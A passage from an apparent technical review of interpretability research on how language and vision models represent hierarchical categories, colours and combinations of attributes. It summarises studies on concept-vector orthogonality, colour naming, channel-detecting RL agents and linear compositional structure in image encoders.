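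The real vectors pass a test that meaningless groups fail, but part of the result still follows from the method. If concept vectors are plain averages, and every animal word belongs to some subcategory, then v(animal) is a weighted average of its subcategories' vectors. The inner products of v(animal) with the refinements must therefore average to zero, whatever the words mean. Using separate samples hardly changes this when the common component is large, because the average of 70% of the words is close to the average of all the words. The experiment's estimator is more elaborate than an average, though Park and colleagues describe the two as similar.

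The individual values are also close to zero, which is an empirical finding. Geometrically, birds, fish and mammals all have about the same projection on v(animal), so the model represents them as animals to about the same degree. The linear readout depends on this property because its most important assumption was that a new instance has all of the common component. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" provide further evidence. They have few words in common, but their vectors had a substantial cosine in Gemma and were nearly orthogonal after shuffling, so shared words cannot explain the similarity.

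The orthogonality also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues only centred the vectors, the cosines were no longer close to zero. Although whitening doesn't change whether a linear readout can separate animal words from other words, because the readout can compensate for any invertible rescaling, it affects which readout a training procedure selects, because margins and weight lengths depend on scale. For a readout trained on unwhitened activations, orthogonality after whitening is therefore only indirect support.

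### Why word statistics would produce this geometry

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the same geometry without requiring concept vectors to behave in any particular way. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur close together in text. Distance in the hierarchy is the number of steps between two words. For example, "flower" is two steps from "tree", by way of "plant", and four steps from "fish", by way of "plant", "organism" and "animal".

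For two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur near each other, and let PᵢPⱼ be the probability expected by chance. Nava and Wyart use the measure

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The measure is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 when they appear together three times as often, and at most 2. In English Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with distance d. The fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235d), which gives 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.014 at four.

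Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors from text, produces vectors whose inner products approximate these values. The matrix M therefore largely determines the geometry of the word vectors, and its eigenvectors give the main directions along which they differ. Each eigenvector has one number per word, and its eigenvalue measures how much the word vectors vary along that direction.

In an example with only four words, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the row for "flower" comes from the fitted curve, which gives 1.967 for the word itself, 0.166 for "tree" and 0.014 each for "bird" and "fish". One of the four patterns contrasts plants with animals, assigning +1 to "flower" and "tree" and −1 to "bird" and "fish". Multiplying this pattern by the row for "flower" entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. The row for "tree" also gives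 about 2.11, and the rows for "bird" and "fish" give about −2.11.

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words alike | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1.80 |

The broad split comes before the fine ones because the similarity of "flower" and "tree" adds to the broad split and subtracts from the fine ones. Including the general words "organism", "plant" and "animal" widens the gap, with 2.71 for the broad split and 1.80 for the fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits run from coarse to fine in any tree with a fixed number of branches at each node, if M is positive, depends only on distance and falls as distance grows.

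Near-orthogonality follows from the symmetry of the tree. If the average of the vectors for "bird" and "fish" represents the category "animal", the refinement for "bird" is half the difference between the two vectors. Its inner product with the average is a quarter of the difference between their squared lengths. Both squared lengths are 1.967, so the inner product is zero. If the average also includes the vector for the word "animal", the cosine is about −0.04, which is nearly orthogonal.

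Nava and Wyart confirmed this on a large scale. They built vectors from the fitted curve alone and estimated concept vectors from separate 70% samples, as Park and colleagues had done. The refinements were again nearly orthogonal to their parents, while randomly chosen parents gave clearly different values. Words left out of the samples also projected more strongly onto their category's vector than random words did, although with more variation than in Gemma. Because the curve takes WordNet distances as its input, this shows that a decline with distance is enough to produce the pattern, but not that real text is regular enough to do so.

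To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted directions with those of real word vectors. They used Gemma's unembedding vectors and word2vec-style vectors computed from Wikipedia counts. Both matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did, even when the shuffling only swapped words within a tree. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than for shuffled vectors.

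The fitted curve also indicates that two sibling words have little in common. In the four-word example, the direction from "flower" to "bird" and the direction from "tree" to "fish" have a cosine of 0.08, so a readout trained on the first pair would give the second pair 8% of the margin it gives the first. By the formula for larger numbers of instances, training on 50 such words on each side would raise this share to about 81%, so a readout trained on many members can detect a category that is barely detectable from any two of them.

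If this explanation is right, a new instance has the common component to the extent that its name appears in the same contexts as the names of the other members. Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry need not be evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. The geometry might still be useful to the model, but that would not be why it exists.

### Longer names and earlier layers

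Both studies rely mainly on single-token words and the last layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) extended the question to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", and to intermediate layers. They call their method linear hierarchical encoding.

The method uses prompts such as "Tokyo is part of". It takes the vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and the vector for its parent, "Japan", at a later one. The computation from the first to the second is nonlinear, so Sakata and colleagues approximate it with a linear map near each training example and average these maps. They then run the averaged map backwards to convert the vector for "Japan" into a direction at the earlier layer. A name's predicted parent is the candidate whose direction has the largest inner product with the name's vector.

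The test used whole branches of each hierarchy that were left out of training. For places, the training data covered Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test data covered Asia and Africa. This is stricter than leaving out random words, but the parents are new as well as the children, so the test shows whether the relation between a child and its parent takes a similar form in other branches. It does not show whether a readout for "Asia" trained on some Asian countries would recognise another Asian country.

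On Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the correct parent in 75% of cases, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. A linear classifier reached 55%, even though its training data included some of the test data, without which it could not have predicted the new parents. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models. They used only facts that the model had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the figures describe how the model encodes facts it knows.

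A language model can classify something correctly at a specific level and wrongly at a more general one, or the reverse. Llama correctly placed "Dolphin" among the cetaceans but gave "Fish" instead of "Mammal" as the next category up. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but correctly gave its region as Eastern Asia and its continent as Asia.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They subtracted the true parent's direction from a name's vector, added another parent's direction and checked whether the model now preferred the new parent. On Llama 3.1 8B, this worked in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. The interventions could fail even when accuracy was high. For organisms, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 80%, but only 12% of the interventions worked.

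One experiment comes close to the separation that Park and colleagues predicted, in which changing the specific concept leaves the general one alone. Sakata and colleagues edited places in Llama 3.1 8B by changing only the country, for example Tokyo's from Japan to China. The model preferred the new country in 42% of cases, and its answers for the region and the continent, which should not have changed, stayed the same in 85%. A failed edit would also leave those answers unchanged, and a weaker baseline method kept them in 87% of cases while changing the country in only 29%. Edits to a country on another continent, such as from Japan to France, are more informative. The model then preferred the new continent in 63% of cases, although the edit had targeted only the country.

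The directions are also partly specific to each domain. A single map for all five domains was 66% accurate, but interventions using it worked in only 36% of cases. When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high while the interventions mostly failed. Directions found in one domain can therefore carry information about membership in another but have little influence on the model's answers there.

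### Mathematical concepts

Mathematical definitions determine exactly which concepts include others. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) tested whether the vectors of such concepts reflect inclusion and found that they do not.

The study covers 201 concepts, about half of which are structures such as groups, rings and metric spaces. For each concept, a language model wrote up to 90 short texts that use it, with instructions not to name it. The concept vector is the average activation at the last token of these texts, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff computed these vectors in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

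If the vectors reflected inclusion, texts about abelian groups would score higher on the vector for "group" than on the vector for an unrelated structure. Related concepts also tend to be closer together in the graph of definitions, so Gangloff compared only pairs at the same distance. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen concept that includes the text's topic scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Every confidence interval included 0.5. The scores also didn't show which concept in a pair was broader. Texts about the narrower concept should score higher on the broader concept's vector than texts about the broader concept score on the narrower one's, but this was true for only 54% to 59% of pairs, which is also compatible with chance.

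The vectors did reflect the distance between structures. In one model, texts about a narrower structure scored 42% as high on a broader structure's vector as texts about the broader structure itself when the two were three steps apart, and 26% as high when they were five steps apart. Simple statistics of the words in the texts showed the same decline. After Gangloff removed the part of the activations that those statistics could predict, the rest no longer reflected distance.

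Hierarchical orthogonality did not hold either. With Park and colleagues' estimator, the refinements of mathematical concepts were not orthogonal to the concepts they refine, and inclusion was still not readable.

The models nevertheless represent whether an object belongs to a category. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements of the form "x is an abelian group" from false ones, and tested it on structures it had not been trained on. The hardest false statements were near misses, in which the object belongs to a broader structure but not to the one named. For example, S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not abelian because the order of two rearrangements matters. The probe separated near misses from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe trained on word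 counts scored 0.20, well below chance.

A different kind of concept vector also did better. Gangloff took questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and read the activation at the object's name, before the question mentions the structure. Subtracting the average activation for non-members from the average for members gave a direction for each structure. Gangloff always left the object being scored out of the averages. The directions ranked members above non-members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original concept vectors on the same questions.

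### Why the mathematical case differs

The positive and negative results differ in how the researchers built the vector for the general concept. Park and colleagues estimated "animal" from the words for its members, so the vectors for "bird" and "animal" came from overlapping lists. Gangloff estimated "group" and "abelian group" from separate collections of texts. That procedure does not make the general vector an average of the specific ones, so the argument that the refinements average out to zero no longer applies. The directions that succeeded in the mathematical study were again built from members and non-members.

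The tests also differ in what they require. How often two words co-occur doesn't depend on which is listed first, so co-occurrence can show that two concepts are close but not which one includes the other. Park and colleagues took that information from WordNet's word lists. Nava and Wyart's results therefore agree with Gangloff's more than their main claims suggest, since both found that word statistics account for closeness.

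Multi-token names and intermediate layers probably don't explain the failure by themselves, because Sakata and colleagues used both and could still read parents from the activations, though they did not test orthogonality. The subject matter could also contribute, since none of these studies built vectors for everyday categories from texts the way Gangloff did for mathematics. Gangloff also changed the texts, the reading position and the subtracted average at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

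A classifier trained on labelled examples resembles the successful cases because it learns from both members and non-members. Even in those cases, the mathematical results show a limit. Gangloff tested six close contrasts. In each, both objects belong to a broader structure but only one belongs to a narrower one. For example, the integers and S₃ are both groups, but only the integers are an abelian group. On texts about the objects, the improved directions ranked members above non-members with an AUC of up to 0.89, but they got at most two of the six close contrasts right. Such a direction can accept both a held-out member and a near miss because both resemble the members it was learned from.

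## Colour: new shades, new colour words and colour relations

The linear readout labels a Dalmatian correctly because of what Dalmatians share with other dogs. Colours lie in a continuous space, so a system can also place a colour it never saw in training by its distance from known ones, as with orange, which lies between red and yellow. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a concept such as colour as a set of values with a distance between them. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) calls the curve or surface that a network's vectors trace as such a concept varies a representation manifold. The manifold for hue is a loop, because hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

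Suppose a network represents each hue as a point on a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180° and blue at 240°. The inner product of two hues is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is high for neighbours. A readout for "warm" that adds the vectors for red and yellow and subtracts those for cyan and blue gives a hue at angle θ the score

3.46·cos(θ − 30°)

Red and yellow each score 3.0. Orange, at 30°, scores 3.46, more than either, even though it was absent from training. The Dalmatian with an orthogonal instance component, by contrast, always scored less than a seen dog. A yellowish green at 90° scores 1.73, and pure green scores 0. How much of the common component a hue has depends on its position, whereas every dog in the dog model had all of it.

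Some colour experiments test whether a system can apply a known name to a new shade, such as "red" to an unfamiliar red. Others test whether it can supply a new colour word, such as "violet", after examples of other colour words. A third kind tests whether it can apply a relation, such as "lighter than", to colours that were absent from its training.

### New shades under known names

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop of hues in three open models that take both images and text. For each of 100 evenly spaced hues, they averaged each model's activations over images of shapes in that hue. The averages formed a closed loop with nearly the same geometry in all three models.

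The loop was not a perfect circle. The similarity between two hues fell steadily until they were about 90° apart, then reached a minimum and in places rose again. On a circle, it would keep falling until 180°. Greens were also closer together than their hues would suggest. That fits the idea that colour names influence the distances, but Savietto and colleagues leave the cause open.

Distances between a model's own colour vectors predict its behaviour better than distances on the colour wheel do. In one task, a model had to choose which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target. Its confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with a measure based on the similarity of its colour vectors, and at 0.60 to 0.66 with the same measure based on hue.

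Savietto and colleagues also tested whether colour vectors apply to new shades. They built a vector for each of six colours from synthetic images that used a single RGB value per colour. (An RGB value gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 255.) They then tested the vectors on 60 photographs of real objects, which varied in shade and lighting. In the activations for each photograph, they replaced the component along the true colour's vector with one along another colour's vector, and asked the model what colour the object was. The three models named the substituted colour in 85%, 88% and 96% of cases. A vector built from one shade of red therefore also captured how the models represent other reds, though the models had probably seen those reds in training.

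How the researchers obtained the vectors made a large difference. When they instead used directions from probes trained to detect each colour, the substitution worked in only 4%, 61% and 4% of cases. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes found directions that separate the training images but that the models do not use. The experiment measured only how the directions affected the models' answers, so the probes might still classify new shades correctly.

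When models name colours freely, they do best on typical shades. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed six models the 330 colour chips that researchers have long used to study how people name colours. On the 111 most typical chips, the models agreed with human names in 83% to 100% of cases. On the full set, they agreed with two computational models of human naming in only 64% to 83% of cases. Part of the drop may come from comparing the answers with computational models instead of human names, and people also agree less with one another about untypical colours.

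A larger test with 957 colours found that models divide the same colour space differently. The models had 21 colour terms in common, which made up about 68% of all answers. One model used "blue" for a wide range of blues, while another distinguished "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Across the models, the colours named "green" varied most in hue, and those named "yellow" or "orange" varied little. The same change in hue may therefore stay within green but leave yellow, so distance to a known example is not enough to determine a colour's name.

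In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tried to separate distance from category structure. They compared 11 image networks with a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. In that model, a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories, for example both red and dark red. Clusters of the networks' representations of the 330 chips matched the main human categories about equally well in every network.

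The networks differed more on partial membership. For each network, Igali and Shamoi correlated its similarities between chips with the similarities that the partial memberships imply. The correlation was 0.67 for the best network, a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The best network of any other type reached 0.58. After they controlled for ordinary colour distance, these correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.28, and that of one network trained on captions fell to about zero. So some networks encode human colour categories beyond what colour distance explains. Igali and Shamoi don't attribute the differences to the training objective alone, because the networks also differ in data and size.

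An older result on human judgements also suggests that the two routes work together. *Estimating Color-Concept Associations from Image Statistics* (Rathore, Leggon and colleagues, 2019) used web images to predict how strongly people associate colours with a concept such as "mango". For concepts left out of the fitting, the best predictions came from counting both the pixels close to a colour and the pixels in the same named colour category.

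### New colour words

In a harder test, the model must supply a colour word that was missing from the examples. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) gave this test to GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2, language models trained only on text. Each prompt paired RGB codes with names, such as (255, 0, 0) with "red", and ended with a new code for the model to name.

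The names came from a list of 367 colours. A prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from one part of the colour space, such as shades near red. The test colours, such as navy blue, came from elsewhere in the space. With no examples, GPT-3 named only 7.3% of the codes correctly.

Tables of RGB codes and colour names are common on the web, so a model could succeed by reproducing memorised pairs. Patel and Pavlick controlled for this by re-pairing the codes and names. In the rotated versions, they turned the whole colour space by 90°, 180° or 270°, which changes the pairs but preserves the distances between colours. In the random version, they assigned names to codes arbitrarily.

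In a simpler rotation, suppose each code takes the name of the colour a third of the way round the wheel, so that the code for red is paired with "green" and the code for yellow with "cyan". The next code is (255, 128, 0), normally orange. A model that relies on memorised pairs will answer "orange", which is now wrong, while one that uses the relations between colours can infer a name between green and cyan, such as "spring green". Under a random mapping, the examples give no information about the new code, so neither strategy should work. If a model still scored well, it would have to be using some other method, such as guessing common colour names.

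The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "First answer" counts only the model's most probable answer, and "any of three" also counts the next two.

| Parameters | First answer: original | First answer: rotated | First answer: random | Any of three: original | Any of three: rotated | Any of three: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 355 million | 6 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
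| 774 million | 11 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 1.5 billion | 10 | 9 | 6 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| 175 billion | 23 | 21 | 11 | 34 | 36 | 13 |

Only the largest model, GPT-3, did clearly better with the original and rotated mappings than with the random one on both measures. Small differences in the table mean little. The smallest model, for example, has a lower score for three answers than for one, which could not happen if both scores came from the same answers.

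The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". This probably explains part of the 11% under the random mapping, because a common word such as "blue" matches many names on the list. When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3's first answer was correct in 19% of cases with the original mapping, 20% with the rotated ones and 8% with the random one, so the pattern remained. Its errors were often close, such as "wine" for "dark red".

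*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the success under rotation is very hard to explain with a look-up table, and that the natural alternative is a representation of the structure of colour space. The result rules out simple recitation, but the model could still be recalling the usual codes and inferring the rotation from the examples. That strategy would also use the relations between colours.

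GPT-3 did much better when the test colours were close to the examples. In a second version of the test, Patel and Pavlick drew the prompt's colours at random from the whole space, so most test colours had an example nearby. GPT-3's first answer was then correct in 42% of cases, and in 41% under rotation. Accuracy was about half as high when the examples came mostly from one region, as one would expect if the model places new colours partly by their distance from known ones. The paper's summary of its main colour test gives a figure of over 40%, which matches the second, easier version.

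The colour words missing from the prompt's examples had appeared in GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 had learned there how "violet" relates to "blue" and "purple", and it used the examples to map those relations to numbers.

### Colour words and perceived colour

This strategy can work only if the relations between colour words resemble those between colours. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, measured this resemblance in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used CIELAB as their reference, a colour space whose axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Distances in this space approximate how different two colours look to people.

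One test used the 18 most common English colour terms to check whether pairs that are similar in the CIELAB colour space are also similar in the model. The best layer's rank correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, depending on the model and how the word vectors were obtained, and most of these correlations were statistically significant. Shuffling the colours removed the match. Warm colours matched better on average than cool ones.

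A second test is less informative about new words, although its result looks stronger. Abdou and colleagues represented each of the 330 chips by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it, then trained a linear map from these averages to CIELAB. On chips left out of training, the map explained about 75 percentage points more of the variance than a control with shuffled colours. But the names of these chips also occurred in training. Such a map could work even if the 18 word vectors were unrelated to one another, because each average would still reflect how often people had called the chip "red" or "orange". Simple word co-occurrence counts did nearly as well as the language models, at 70 to 72 points. The similarity test is therefore better evidence about the geometry of the words, and it indicates a real but loose match.

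More recent models do not show a much closer match. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined six open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each layer's representations of colour descriptions with CIELAB, scoring the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). On large collections of descriptions, the scores stayed below about 0.2. They were highest in the early layers and typically about 80% lower at the last layer.

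The match was much better for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red" (0.31 to 0.41 in the best layer), than for those without one, such as "dull teal" (0.07 to 0.10). A system that places new colours by the relations between words should therefore do better with "dark green" than with "teal". These models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the figures may not apply to those.

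In the sixth layer of one model, a linear probe told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, despite a weak match between the model's representations and the whole colour space. The probe needs only one direction that separates warm from cool, so the distances between individual colours don't all have to be accurate. Words such as "red" also recur across the descriptions, so the probe could do well by learning which words name warm colours. Loyola and colleagues report that layers with a better match to CIELAB also give more accurate probes, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were significant.

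### "Lighter" and "darker" on new colours

A system can learn a relation between colours and apply it to new colours, even if it has no names for them. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained an agent, a program that moves through simulated rooms and learns from rewards. In one task, the agent saw two objects in different shades of the same colour and received the instruction "lighter" or "darker". The training colours were green, blue, cyan, yellow, pink, brown and orange, and the test colours were red, magenta, grey and purple.

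The agent did significantly better than chance on the new colours but made errors. In a parallel task, it learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten kinds of object and applied them almost perfectly to five new kinds. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the human sense of "lighter" is hard to infer from RGB values and a few colours.

Suppose an agent scores the lightness of two objects with a linear readout and compares the scores, as a reward model does to rank two responses. Suppose also that the shades of each colour differ only in brightness, and that the readout adds up the green and blue light but ignores the red. This rule gives the right answer for all seven training colours, because each contains some green or blue. It fails on pure red, since (255, 0, 0) and (128, 0, 0) both score zero. Hermann and colleagues did not show that their agent used such a rule, but the training colours would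 have allowed it.

### Agents that detected one colour channel

A later paper, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), found a similar rule behind an apparent preference for colour. In an earlier experiment, agents had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, the agents usually went to the gem, as if they had learned "yellow" rather than "line". Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze with pure colours.

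In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred a green line to the yellow gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain both results.

The agents received each image as three channels for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in the red and green channels, so an agent could find the yellow line using either one. In a maze with a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects and may choose the line because it has the familiar shape. An agent using the same detector can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape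 in another.

To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, so the choice of channel was a large part of the cause but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

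Chance differences in training could also produce rare behaviour. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn more general concepts, and that real images rarely contain pure one-channel colours.

An agent that reliably finds yellow objects may only be detecting green light. Testing it on more yellow objects would not reveal this, but having it choose between a pure red line and a pure green one can.

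## New combinations of familiar attributes

Suppose a classifier learns colours and shapes from red cubes, blue cubes and red balls, and then receives a picture of a blue ball. Both the colour and the shape occurred in training, but never together. Such cases are common because a few values can make many combinations. For example, ten colours, ten shapes and ten backgrounds make 1,000 combinations from 30 values.

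In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, readouts trained on some combinations of attributes can be right about all the others only if each representation is a sum of one vector per attribute, with the directions for different attributes at right angles.

### The grid and three requirements

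Uselis and colleagues arrange all inputs in a grid with one axis per attribute and one cell per combination, so two colours and two shapes make four cells. The training support is the set of cells with training examples, here red cube, blue cube and red ball. A rule states which supports are valid, meaning the system should generalise from any of them.

The encoder, the network that computes the representations, stays fixed, and gradient descent trains a separate linear readout on top of it for each attribute. The setting also covers CLIP, which turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector that works as a linear readout for images. Uselis and colleagues require three things of such a system.

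Divisibility means that every combination has a region of the representation space where the readouts together output that combination. Suppose there are three attributes with two values each, but the representation has only two dimensions. Each readout's boundary is a line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. There are eight combinations, so at least one has no region and the readouts can never output it. In general, the representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are attributes, however many values each attribute has.

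Transferability means that readouts trained on any valid set of attribute combinations classify every combination correctly. If the training set contains no blue balls, for example, the colour readout must still output "blue" for a picture of one, and the shape readout must output "ball". Divisibility guarantees that a region for blue balls exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the model maps pictures of blue balls to that region.

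Stability means that readouts trained on different valid supports give the same probabilities for every input. Suppose a colour readout trained without blue balls gives a purplish cube a 70% probability of being red. For the system to be stable, a colour readout trained without red cubes must also give it 70%. If it gave 40%, the system would be unstable, even if both readouts classified all four combinations of colour and shape correctly.

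### Three cells fix the fourth

The main proposition concerns attributes with two values each and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. If all three requirements hold, the representation of each cell is a sum, which for colour and shape is

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

and the directions of the two attributes are orthogonal:

(u(red) − u(blue)) · (u(cube) − u(ball)) = 0

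The proposition holds for two rules about valid supports. With q attributes, the first rule allows any set of 2^(q−1) + 1 cells, one more than half the grid. The second allows any set made up of one cell and the q cells that each differ from it in a single attribute. For six attributes, a support has 33 of the 64 cells under the first rule and 7 under the second. For colour and shape, both rules allow any three of the four cells.

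The sum determines the missing cell from the other three:

z(blue, ball) = z(blue, cube) + z(red, ball) − z(red, cube)

In other words, changing a red ball to blue moves the representation exactly as changing a red cube to blue does.

The proof uses the maximum-margin readout. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the direction of that readout whenever a linear readout can separate the training data. We can scale the colour readout so that the training examples nearest the boundary score 1 for red and −1 for blue. If the support lacks the blue ball, the blue cube is the only blue example, so it scores exactly −1. Each of the four cells is the only one of its colour in some support, and stability makes the readout the same for all supports. Both red cells therefore score 1 and both blue cells score −1. By the same reasoning, the shape readout gives both cubes 1 and both balls −1.

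The weights of a maximum-margin readout point along the shortest line between the two groups. When the blue ball is missing, this line runs from the blue cube to a point somewhere between the red cube and the red ball. When the red ball is missing, it runs from a point somewhere between the blue cube and the blue ball to the red cube. The readout is the same in both cases, so the two lines are the same vector. In the first case, moving along the line cannot raise the shape score, because the line starts at a cube and may end partly towards the red ball. In the second, it cannot lower the score, because the line may start partly towards the blue ball and ends at a cube. The shape score therefore cannot change, and the line must run straight from the blue cube to the red cube.

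The same argument for balls gives the same vector, so changing the colour adds the same vector for both shapes. Adding it leaves the shape score unchanged, so it is orthogonal to the weights of the shape readout. Those weights point along the vector from ball to cube, so the colour vector is orthogonal to the shape vector.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued attributes. If the representations are sums with orthogonal directions, training on any valid support gives the same correct readouts. A support of more than half the grid always contains two cells that differ only in colour, and the colour direction can be identified from such a pair. Half the grid may not be enough. If the training data contain only red cubes and blue balls, colour and shape always change together, so shape becomes a shortcut feature for colour.

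### When a readout gets the new combination wrong

Suppose the first coordinate of a representation encodes colour and the second encodes shape, so that the red cube is at (1, 1), the blue cube at (−1, 1) and the red ball at (1, −1). The maximum-margin colour readout for these three combinations is the first coordinate, with the boundary at zero. Adding the colour and shape components puts the blue ball at (−1, −1), where the readout gives −1, the correct value for blue.

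Now suppose the encoder adds an interaction term, a component that appears only when blue and ball occur together. The representations of the three training combinations don't change, and neither does the readout.

| Interaction term | Representation of the blue ball | Colour score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −1 | Blue |
| (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5 | Blue |
| (1.5, 0) | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | Red |

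The readout still works when the interaction term is small, but it fails once the term exceeds 1 in the colour direction. An interaction along a third coordinate, which is constant in the training data, would not affect the score.

Even with the largest interaction in the table, a colour readout trained on all four cells would make no errors. It would put the boundary at 0.75, between the blue ball at 0.5 and the red cells at 1. This accuracy does not show that a readout trained on fewer combinations will transfer to the ones left out, and the same is true of an ordinary decoder of brain activity. The boundary also moves from 0 to 0.75 if the training set has the blue ball but lacks the red cube, which illustrates a failure of stability.

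A colour readout can also fail when the representation is a sum of colour and shape directions that are not orthogonal. If the red ball moves to (2.5, −1) and the cubes stay in place, the formula puts the blue ball at (0.5, −1), with no interaction term. The colour readout trained on the other three cells is still the first coordinate. It classifies the blue ball as red because changing a cube to a ball also moves the representation 1.5 units in the colour direction.

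### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in pretrained image encoders, including SigLIP, which learns from captioned images as CLIP does, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Each of their three main datasets covers every combination of its attributes. PUG-Animal contains computer-generated animals against different backgrounds, dSprites contains simple shapes, and their version of MPI3D contains photographs of real objects. Their version of dSprites has six attributes and 180,000 combinations.

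The estimated vector for "red" was the average representation of all red images minus the average representation of all images. The sum of the vectors for each image's attributes was then compared with the image's actual representation. R² is the share of the variation in the representations that these sums explain, with 1 for a perfect fit.

R² can be misleadingly high when one attribute dominates the variation. In an artificial example, the representation contained no information about the second attribute, yet R² was 0.99. Whitening reduced it to 0.56, so Uselis and colleagues whitened the representations. They also kept only the directions used by linear probes for the attributes, because encoders represent much else.

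Measured this way, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained encoders. Every pretrained encoder did better than a network with random weights, which had an R² between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset. Sums therefore explained only about half of the variation in the directions the probes use. The rest was spread over many directions, so a few large interaction terms cannot account for it.

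The directions for different attributes were close to orthogonal. Their average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders and 0.32 in the random network. Independent random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these encoders, would average about 0.03, so some overlap remains. Directions for values of the same attribute had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.55, but this is harder to interpret because subtracting the average accounts for part of it. For example, an attribute with two values always gets two exactly opposite vectors.

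Most ordered attributes also needed few dimensions. In one CLIP-type model, a single direction captured at least 95% of the variation among the vectors for six sizes in dSprites, and four directions did so for ten vertical positions in MPI3D. Unordered attributes, such as the kind of animal, needed more. When each attribute needs fewer dimensions, a representation of fixed size can encode more attributes in orthogonal directions.

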